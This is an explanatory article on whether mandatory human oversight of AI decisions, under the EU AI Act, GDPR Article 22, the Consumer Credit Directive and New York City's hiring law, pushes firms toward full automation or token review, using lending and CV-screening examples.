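# Does mandatory human oversight push firms toward fully autonomous AI?

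## What do oversight rules require, and how can a firm respond?

A human oversight requirement is a legal duty to have a person make the decision, or be able to monitor, review, override or stop an AI system. Lending, hiring, road transport and defence all have such rules. Legislators adopt them to guard against machine error and to keep someone accountable for the result. Critics say the rules may backfire. Review costs money, and a firm that must pay for it may prefer to remove people from the process altogether, or to keep them only for show.

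A consumer lender in Germany might use an AI system to score loan applications and, so far, have had staff look only at the doubtful ones. EU member states had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* lists instalment loans, small loans and buy-now-pay-later schemes among the products the new law covers. Article 18 of the directive, in the text from the Council of the EU, gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the credit check involves automated processing of personal data. They can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that turns someone down must also tell them about this right.

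So the lender needs people who can reopen a score. The EU AI Act will impose a wider duty, requiring that people be able to oversee certain "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit assessment, while they run. The EU postponed this duty in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date.

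### Where the person stands

With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. At the lender, a loan officer opens every file, reads the score alongside the payslips, and grants or refuses the loan. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The officer watches decisions as they go out, withdraws any that look wrong, and can halt the system if refusals jump. Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without anyone reviewing the individual case, though staff may still test the model or study past refusals.

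Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. An in-the-loop process produces no effective decision without the person's contribution, whereas an on-the-loop process runs to its end unless the person intervenes. An older, widely used scale of automation places the two arrangements one level apart. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step is a change in kind. It also changes the wage bill, because the work of approving decisions grows with every application, while one person can watch a great many automatic decisions. Baum and Laux also count a periodic audit of logs as on-the-loop involvement, but such an audit can alter only later decisions, so an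 applicant who has already been refused is in the same position as under full automation.

A person's position does not settle how much influence the person has. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a device from computability theory, the oracle machine, which is a program that can pause and consult an outside source. Here the outside source is the human. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers would lead the machine to different outputs, and pressing the stop button does not count as a different output. This yields three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

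- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end. The planner offers the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient one, and the driver picks.
- In involved interaction there are several, with no limit fixed in advance. The planner asks when the driver must arrive and who else is coming, and may end up recommending the train.

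A loan officer who can delay a refusal but cannot approve the loan is doing trivial monitoring, whatever their job title. Baum and Laux make the related point that an officer who clicks "approve" on every file without judging any of them is in the loop, because the click is necessary, but provides no oversight.

### Four kinds of rule

Oversight rules differ in what sets them off, and the difference decides what a firm gains or loses by removing a person.

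A use-based rule applies because of what a system is used for, regardless of the role a human plays. The AI Act's oversight duty for credit scoring, for example, still applies if a lender stops employing loan officers. Similarly, the Consumer Credit Directive's new right to a review covers any credit check that involves automated processing, whether or not a loan officer signs the decision.

An automation-triggered rule applies only when no human takes a real part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under such a rule, the lender takes on the duty if it removes the officer and avoids it by keeping one, so it may be tempted to claim human involvement when the officer does little. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find the same temptation in the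 EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. They argue that the exclusion gave firms an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop without saying more about what the human did.

A reserved-decision rule requires a human to make a particular decision. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works on defence surveillance, where national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions. This rules out on-the-loop deployment, however good the technology becomes.

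A staged permit requires a human until the firm shows that the system is safe without one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, issues one permit for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver and another for testing them without one. Such permits lead firms towards full automation by design, so it would be odd to call that a backfire unless firms removed the human before the system was safe.

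### What the lender can do

Legislators hope that firms will respond with real review. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, adopts four conditions for it from earlier research. The reviewer needs a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, the authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. Meeting these conditions takes effort. The lender has to build an interface that shows more than a score, train its officers, give them time, and avoid punishing those who overrule the system.

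A firm can imitate human oversight at low cost through token review, in which a reviewer formally approves AI outputs but has no time, information or authority to change them. The EDPS describes a system that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

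The lender can also fully automate its decisions and let every score take effect. The Consumer Credit Directive does not itself require anyone to look at a file before the applicant gets an answer, so a lender could comply with it by automating all first decisions and keeping a small team that properly reviews them when applicants ask. Other laws may still prevent this.

A firm can also redesign the system so that the rule no longer covers it. In the European Commission's example from public services, an AI system that identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside one high-risk category, so long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. A lender might try something similar by letting the AI read payslips and leaving the credit judgement to its staff. Another option is to move the activity to a place where the duty does not apply. A consumer lender that moves its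 office but keeps its German customers probably gains little, however, because the credit rules protect the borrower. Both moves are forms of regulatory arbitrage, the practice of arranging location, design or legal classification so that a stricter rule does not apply. The Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to ensure that firms cannot get round its provisions through the wording of their loan agreements.

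Finally, the lender can stop using AI, though this may not free it from every duty. A points table in a spreadsheet is not an AI system in the ordinary sense, but it still processes personal data automatically, and the applicant would keep the right to a human review. That right would end only if the lender went back to having officers assess files by hand.

Firms can combine these responses. A large lender would probably approve small loans automatically, have staff actually review mortgages, and have them just sign the decisions on loans in between.

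### Telling a push from a trend

An oversight rule pushes a firm towards full automation only if the firm fully automates more decisions than it would have without the rule. The size of the push is *A*₁ − *A*₀, where *A*₁ is the share of decisions the firm fully automates under the rule and *A*₀ is the share it would have fully automated without it. Nobody can observe *A*₀ directly, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from similar firms that the rule doesn't cover.

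The rule's effect depends on how much our lender would have automated without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the lender automates 60 per cent of its decisions before the rule arrives and 90 per cent two years later. If a comparable lender without the rule also went from 60 to 90, the rule did not push our lender to automate more. If the other lender reached only 75, the rule may account for 15 percentage points, provided that the two would otherwise have moved alike. If the other lender reached 98, the rule held automation back, even though the regulated lender shed most of its reviewers under it.

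The comparison matters because firms have strong reasons to remove people even without oversight rules. AI systems get cheaper and better, and salaries do not fall to match. Most practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described a human in the loop as their current default and expected to move to a human on the loop. One of them, from the energy industry, said that building confidence in a system would make it possible to "incrementally release the human". *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) extends this idea to company boards. It argues that once autonomous tools outperform human tax specialists, directors could probably meet their duties without any human check, and that the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time". Neither account gives oversight rules as a reason for removing people.

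Firms prepare for laws before they apply, so a simple comparison of the months before and after the legal date would miss early changes. For example, the AI Act's duties for credit scoring moved at short notice from August 2026 to December 2027, and a lender may already have hired or dropped reviewers because of them.

The same test applies to token review. If the lender would otherwise have had careful reviewers, and the rule turned their work into a formality, the rule did harm. If it would have had no reviewers, the token reviewer replaced nobody, and the harm is the expense and any false reassurance to applicants.

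### The backfire argument

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs:

1. Real review is costly to the firm.
2. Removing the human is legal, or at least cheap to get away with.
3. What the firm saves by removing the human exceeds the penalty it can expect.
4. Therefore the firm removes the human.

Some technical research supports the concern about cost. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems in practice, finds that continuous manual validation raises cost and mental workload, and that reviewers may disagree about what counts as correct. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that too many approval requests reduce the efficiency gained from delegation and can make the reviews worse. Neither finding shows that review costs more than it is worth. A loan officer who catches enough bad loans, for example, saves the lender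 at least as much as it spends on her.

Whether full automation is legal depends on the kind of rule. It breaches a reserved-decision rule, and it breaches a staged permit until the firm has earned the next stage. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, observes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the AI Act requires a person able to override the system, and that a regulator cannot easily verify this ability. The regulator can, however, see whether the firm appointed and trained someone. If that is right, a missing overseer is much easier to detect than one who never disagrees with the system, and a firm bent on saving money has more reason to choose token review than full automation.

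The expected cost of a fine is proportional to the chance of getting caught, but a firm that automates may also have to pay to bring people back if a later law requires them. *When Not to Automate* (2026) includes this cost in its proposed scoring method for firms deciding which jobs to automate. The method's measure of regulatory exposure gives 40 per cent of the weight to the consequences of the decision for customers, 40 per cent to the legal setting (including any mandate for human review) and 20 per cent to the cost of reversal. A loan-approval role in the UK, with an assumed reversal cost of €200,000, scores about 0.85, and the method recommends keeping a mix of human and machine. The proposed weights don't show how firms actually behave, but it is plausible that an oversight rule, even one that firms merely expect, gives them a reason to keep people. This counts against the argument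 that such rules push firms toward full automation.

The argument also rests on the unstated premise that, without the rule, the firm would have kept a person. It is not obvious why requiring a reviewer would cause a willing reviewer to lose her job. The most likely explanation is that the lender would have been content with light, partial review, but the rule makes light review as burdensome as thorough review, and the lender can avoid the burden by having no reviewer. This requires the rule to burden a system with people in it more than one without. If the burden is equal, removing the officer saves only her salary, which the lender could have saved before the rule existed.

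## Can a firm escape the EU AI Act by removing the human?

A firm cannot escape the high-risk duties of the EU AI Act by removing the human, because those duties depend on what the system is used for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, such as employment, education and essential services, and names the uses within each that make a system high-risk. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose and therefore does not affect its classification.

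Take an employer with 1,000 applications for a job and time for 20 interviews. It buys an AI tool that reads each CV, scores it and ranks the applicants. The employer could use the tool in three ways:

- With no human, the tool invites the top 20 and rejects everyone else.
- With a token reviewer, an assistant receives the 20 names and clicks "confirm". She cannot see the other CVs and may not change the list.
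- With a real reviewer, a recruiter reads the top 60 CVs and a sample of the rest, sees what lay behind the scores, and replaces candidates when she disagrees.

Recruitment and selection are on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk in all three cases, and dismissing the recruiter would not change that. The classification therefore does not create the unequal burden that the backfire argument rests on. The duties could still create one, depending on how much they require for each person involved.

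### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, the firm that develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires the provider to design and build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even when users misuse the system in ways the provider could have foreseen. A CV tool that showed only a list of names would probably fall short, because a recruiter could not tell a good ranking from a bad one.

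Oversight must also be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build measures into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. For the CV tool, the provider might add a screen that explains each score and instruct employers to check a sample of rejected applicants.

Article 14(4) then lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

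- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

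Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no provision of EU law that named a cognitive bias before the item on automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this item as a duty to notify, which a sentence in the manual would satisfy. They argue for a stricter reading, in which a provider must also check whether its warnings work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

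They also point out that the Act gives the awareness duty to the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the employer sets the recruiter's workload, training and working conditions. If the employer allows her thirty seconds per CV, a well-designed interface will not help much.

Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2). According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that this also obliges deployers to make their staff aware of automation bias, as far as the deployers control its causes.

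The assistant who may only click "confirm" does not meet this standard, since she has no authority over the list. But a firm may think she does. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) supports Bauer's point that regulators cannot easily verify an overseer's ability to override, observing that traditional compliance tests are a poor fit for effective oversight.

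The employer has further duties that do not depend on having a human reviewer. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law.

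### Approval of each decision, or the ability to intervene

None of the abilities listed in Article 14(4) requires a person to approve each output. For example, a person can have the ability to override the system in any situation without reviewing every one.

The Act does require human approval in one field, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 26(10) also bars the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects for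 someone solely on the basis of output from a system that identifies people from recordings after the event.

These provisions would be largely redundant if Article 14 already required human approval in every case. The duty to inform people supports the same conclusion. It covers high-risk systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions", so the legislators expected some of these systems to decide by themselves. The Act therefore generally allows a human on the loop, and requires a human in the loop only for certain biometric uses.

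So the AI Act allows the employer's CV tool to send invitations and rejections without anyone approving them, though Article 22 of the GDPR may still prohibit this. But Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires the employer to appoint a competent person who monitors the tool and can reverse what it does, so having no human oversight at all is a breach.

It remains unclear how little oversight is enough. Article 14 sets no maximum number of decisions per overseer and no minimum share of cases to inspect, so the limit has to come from the words "effectively" and "proportionate". An overseer who learned of rejections from a monthly summary, after the employer had filled the job, could hardly reverse any of them, and a court would probably find that insufficient. A firm could defend a wide range of arrangements between that and having a recruiter read every CV.

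Technical standards may narrow this range. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others are still in development, so a firm planning its staffing has little official guidance on what Article 14 will mean in practice.

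A monitor can sometimes notice a problem that a reviewer might miss. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which ten women and ten men apply for a job and an AI system selects three of the women and four of the men for interview. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Here the rates are 30 and 40 per cent, a ratio of 75 per cent, which signals possible unfairness. A recruiter who judges one CV at a time could easily miss this pattern, but a monitor watching the totals would see it. She would then have to decide what it means, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that she should apply EU non-discrimination law and need not accept the provider's threshold. With so few applicants, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

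The duties could still affect how many people a firm keeps. Suppose an employer has 30 recruiters who glance at the rankings. If it counts all 30 as overseers, it must train and support them and give them real authority. If it lets the tool decide and appoints two monitors, it must do this for only two. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the cost per overseer gives the employer some reason to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but no reason to remove the last two. Only the extra cost of training and support, not the saved salaries, could count as a push toward automation.

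The provider can prevent this shift. If its instructions require a recruiter to check every shortlist, the employer has to comply. A provider might prefer to prescribe light oversight, since a tool that needs fewer staff is easier to sell, but it is also responsible for making effective oversight possible. Laux and Ruschemeier describe how a provider may instead design a system that encourages people to overrule it, for instance by warning that its output may be wrong, to avoid blame for automation bias. The deployer then loses out whenever someone overrules a correct result. A firm that found its reviewers were making the tool's results worse would have another reason to employ fewer of them.

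### The exemptions favour human work

Article 6(3) offers a way out of the high-risk category for systems on the Annex III list. A provider can exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates in its draft guidelines:

- *A narrow procedural task.* The system turns scanned documents into text, detects duplicates, or sorts school applications by the grade applied for.
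- *An improvement to finished human work.* It flags contradictions in a completed assessment without changing the outcome.
- *A check on decision patterns.* It compares completed human decisions with earlier ones, for example to find anomalies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
- *A preparatory task.* It indexes files, or finds the legal provisions that an official will need.

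The conditions share the rationale that a system meeting one of them does not materially influence the decision, so the Commission reads them narrowly. A system that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than a preparatory task. The CV tool does both, so it meets neither condition. It also cannot count as improving or checking finished human work, because it ranks the applicants before any recruiter has assessed them.

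Human involvement can help a provider qualify for an exemption, but only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. The Commission states that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by adding a requirement that a human be involved. Having an assistant click "confirm" therefore does not help an employer get an exemption, and neither does having a careful recruiter start from the tool's ranking.

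To use the exemption for pattern checks, the employer would have to reverse the order of work. Recruiters would first assess all 1,000 applicants themselves. The software would then flag decisions that departed from past practice, and someone would reconsider them. The Commission wants this review to be meaningful and comprehensive, covering what the first assessor considered as well as the software's result. The employer would therefore need more recruiters than before. This is a fairly strong answer to the fear that oversight rules drive people out, because the exemptions in Article 6(3) are available only to firms that leave the judgement to humans.

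Even reversing the order of work can fail to exempt a system, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or performance at work. The CV tool does this. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system looks for deviations from a firm's past recruitment decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might otherwise qualify for the exemption as a pattern check, but it loses the exemption because it profiles the recruiters. A customs system that estimates a shipment's risk from its route and container number does no profiling, because it evaluates goods. Grouping people by age, sex or height is also not necessarily profiling if nobody draws predictions or conclusions from the grouping.

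Credit scoring involves profiling too, so the lender from the previous section could not exempt its scoring system. It would have a better case for exempting its payslip reader, if the tool only copies figures into a form.

The exemption's weak point is that the provider assesses its own system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority reviews this assessment before the system reaches the market, and that the conditions for exemption set no standards for the role of the human who supposedly decides. A system meant only as support may still sway a person who trusts it too much. Article 14 is partly meant to counter this automation bias, but it does not apply once the provider has declared the system exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to address automation bias in the assessment itself.

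Their article appeared before the draft guidelines, which answer part of the objection. If authorities accept the European Commission's reading, a provider can no longer call a recommendation on an individual applicant "preparatory", even if it insists that a human decides. But the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

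Authorities have ways to catch a wrong self-assessment. Before marketing an exempted system, the provider must document which condition it relies on and why the system does not profile anyone, and must register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can re-examine the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

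*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the requirement to register exempted systems in the database. It deleted two of the required items from the form, but its preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". An employer can therefore still look up whether the seller of a CV tool has claimed an exemption.

### Splitting, relabelling and simpler software

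A provider might try to split the CV tool into modules that look harmless. One extracts data from the CVs, another compares the data with the job description, and a third sorts the results. The European Commission would treat them as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The whole system is then classified as high-risk, even if one module could have been exempt on its own. The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI components take a series of linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

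A separate module can stay outside the Act's high-risk rules. If the employer used the extraction software only to archive old applications, it would play no part in choosing whom to interview. Once its output affects how candidates are ranked, there is little reason to treat it separately.

Nor can a firm easily escape the Act by relabelling its system. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the European Commission, the seller of a general AI assistant cannot rely on terms of service that forbid use in recruitment if its examples or marketing promote that use. An employer that turns a general assistant into a CV-ranking tool may itself become the provider in law, and take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

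A firm can escape the Act most completely by using software that is not AI. The Act defines AI as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the Commission accepts that some automated decision-making falls outside this definition. Laux and Ruschemeier think the scoring system of SCHUFA, the German credit agency, is unlikely to count as AI under the Act. If they are right, Article 14 does not cover some software that greatly affects people's lives.

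An employer could replace its AI tool with a fixed table that awards five points for a degree and two for each year of experience, then invite the 20 applicants with the most points. The AI Act would not require anyone to oversee the table. This is the clearest case in which the Act might cause a firm to remove its reviewers, because the firm could drop the AI, the recruiter and the oversight duty together. But the table would select applicants more crudely, and the employer might need recruiters to make up for its mistakes. Data protection law would still apply. Moving abroad might not avoid the Act either, since it covers some firms outside the EU.

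### The dates, and an exit for early systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it changed when they apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to all Annex III systems, including both the CV tool and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The reasons given in the preamble are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

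The regulation also clarified an exception for systems on the market before these dates. The Act will apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. The exception covers every unit of the same type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of its CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged tool after December without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

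This exit could matter more for human oversight than any of the others. It applies as long as the system's design does not change significantly, and dismissing a recruiter does not obviously change the design. If it doesn't, a private employer with an early CV tool could start with a real reviewer, remove her in 2028, and have no oversight duty under the Act. The exception does not push the employer to remove her, because the employer would have had the same freedom without the Act. But replacing the tool's underlying model with a better one would probably count as a significant change, and with AI improving quickly, few firms will want to keep a 2027 system for long.

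The classification guidelines may still change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July 2026 as the end of the public consultation, and in September its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page still called the guidelines a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

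Since the high-risk duties do not yet apply, nobody can observe how firms behave when authorities enforce them.

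## What happens when a law applies only to decisions made without a human?

A law that applies only to decisions made without a human gives firms a reason to involve a person, if only for show, rather than automate fully. The best-known example is Article 22 of the GDPR. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, it has a record of court rulings and fines, because it has applied since 2018.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

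Article 22 covers solely automated decisions only if they have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read the article as a prohibition in principle, which a firm can breach even if the person affected never invokes it. The prohibition has three exceptions:

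- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it decides automatically and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. A lender whose loan officers really decide has none of these duties under Article 22, although its customers keep a separate right to a review under the Consumer Credit Directive.

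Joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 make the contract exception hard to use. The authorities consider automation not "necessary" if the firm could reach the same goal less intrusively, which it often can by having a person decide. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have to sift them automatically. The employer with 1,000 CVs has a weaker case. It could ask applicants for consent instead, but people who want a job are hardly free to refuse.

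So the employer has good reason to add a human reviewer. Under the same guidelines, however, a firm cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The law firm Hogan Lovells likewise takes "solely" to mean without "meaningful and active human participation". Article 22 therefore still applies to the employer if the assistant may only click "confirm".

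The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It argued that employees in its risk team had made these decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. It considered their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. The court also ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about its drivers.

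These rulings make token review riskier. A firm that relies on its reviewers must be able to prove what they do, and honest records of token review would count against it.

Uber also made some decisions with no human involved. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 for this in August 2026, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software had blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* places the deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

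If so, Uber has moved away from full automation, as one would expect under Article 22. It is hard to say how much of the change is due to that article, because a separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to apply by December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The fine came six years after the drivers first complained to CNIL, so a firm with less public attention might reasonably expect to automate for a long time before anyone stopped it.

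### When a score counts as the decision

A firm could keep a person at the end of a process even though an automated system's output has already determined the result. This was the issue in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others with similar characteristics. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

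The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly to include acts that significantly affect a person without binding them legally. SCHUFA's score was such an act because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The CJEU also wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Two firms could also easily circumvent the prohibition in Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

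A loan officer's approval at the bank therefore does not exempt the agency from Article 22. To keep scoring in this way, the agency must qualify for one of the article's three exceptions. A German provision on credit scores might authorise the scoring, but the referring court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with Article 22, partly because it regulates only the use of scores, not their creation.

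An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU did not say what share of refusals would be enough for a score to count as a decision. If a bank's officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, they might be clicking through the files, or they might have read each one carefully and found that the score was usually right. The CJEU's test depends on the influence of the score rather than the effort of the officer, so a very accurate score might count as a decision even when the reviewers are diligent. An agency that wants to avoid this has to persuade its clients to give the score less weight, and it cannot control how carefully their officers review the files.

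### Britain and the EU loosen the rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a set of rules that apply only to solely automated decisions, but weakens them. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which should make it harder to avoid the rules by having a person sign off on a decision determined by a score. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

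But a British firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. It has to inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender that assigns an officer to every ordinary loan application therefore avoids only some notices and a complaints procedure. If the notices and procedure cost less than paying the officers, the lender has little legal reason to employ them.

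The European Commission has proposed a similar loosening. According to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. In its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi found that a compromise text among the member states appeared to have removed this structural change.

The contract exception may still widen. The preamble to a May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU states that a firm may automate a decision even if a human could also make it, but that the firm should use the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods. The firm would then compare automated methods only with each other, whereas under the 2018 guidelines it must also compare them with a human decision.

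None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, before negotiating with the member states.

If the May wording became law, the German lender could probably take its officers off first decisions without asking for consent, and keep a few for customers who contest the result. Article 22 probably holds the share of fully automated decisions below what firms would choose without it (*A*₁ is less than *A*₀), and a weaker Article 22 would let the share rise towards that level. The rise would come from loosening regulation, although an observer might blame regulation itself.

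### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. The law does not require human oversight, but it covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, so whether the law applies depends partly on the human's role.

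Under the city's narrow definition of this phrase, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. For example, the law covers an employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent, and a recruiter's assessment and a work sample 30 per cent each. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, the law no longer applies, although a low score hurts a candidate almost as much as before. The employer cannot avoid the law this way if the tool rejects 940 of 1,000 applicants before the recruiter reads anything, because it relies on the score alone for those 940.

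In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues published a study in which 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for the documents the law requires. They found bias audits from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and candidate notices from 13.

The study cannot show whether the other employers added a recruiter, or pretended to, in order to escape the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may use them and have good reason to think the law doesn't cover them, or may be breaking it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because an employer need not publish its reasons for considering itself exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit does not prove that the employer broke the law. They also did not measure how many recruiters the employers had before and after the law took effect, so the study cannot detect a push toward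 or away from full automation.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller gives more support to the explanation that employers ignored the law. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $500.

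An employer in this position doesn't need to redesign its hiring to avoid an audit, because it can skip the audit and will probably face no penalty. Local Law 144 is therefore poor evidence on whether firms add people to their decisions when a law applies only to automated ones. Such a law can change firms' behaviour only if they expect to have to comply with it.

### Why careful review counts in California but rarely in Colorado

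California and Colorado impose similar duties, but under different conditions. Both states cover important decisions in fields such as lending and employment, and require that people get information about automated decisions and some way to challenge or avoid them.

California's regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must notify people before using the technology, give them access to information about it and, in many cases, let them opt out. It can often avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

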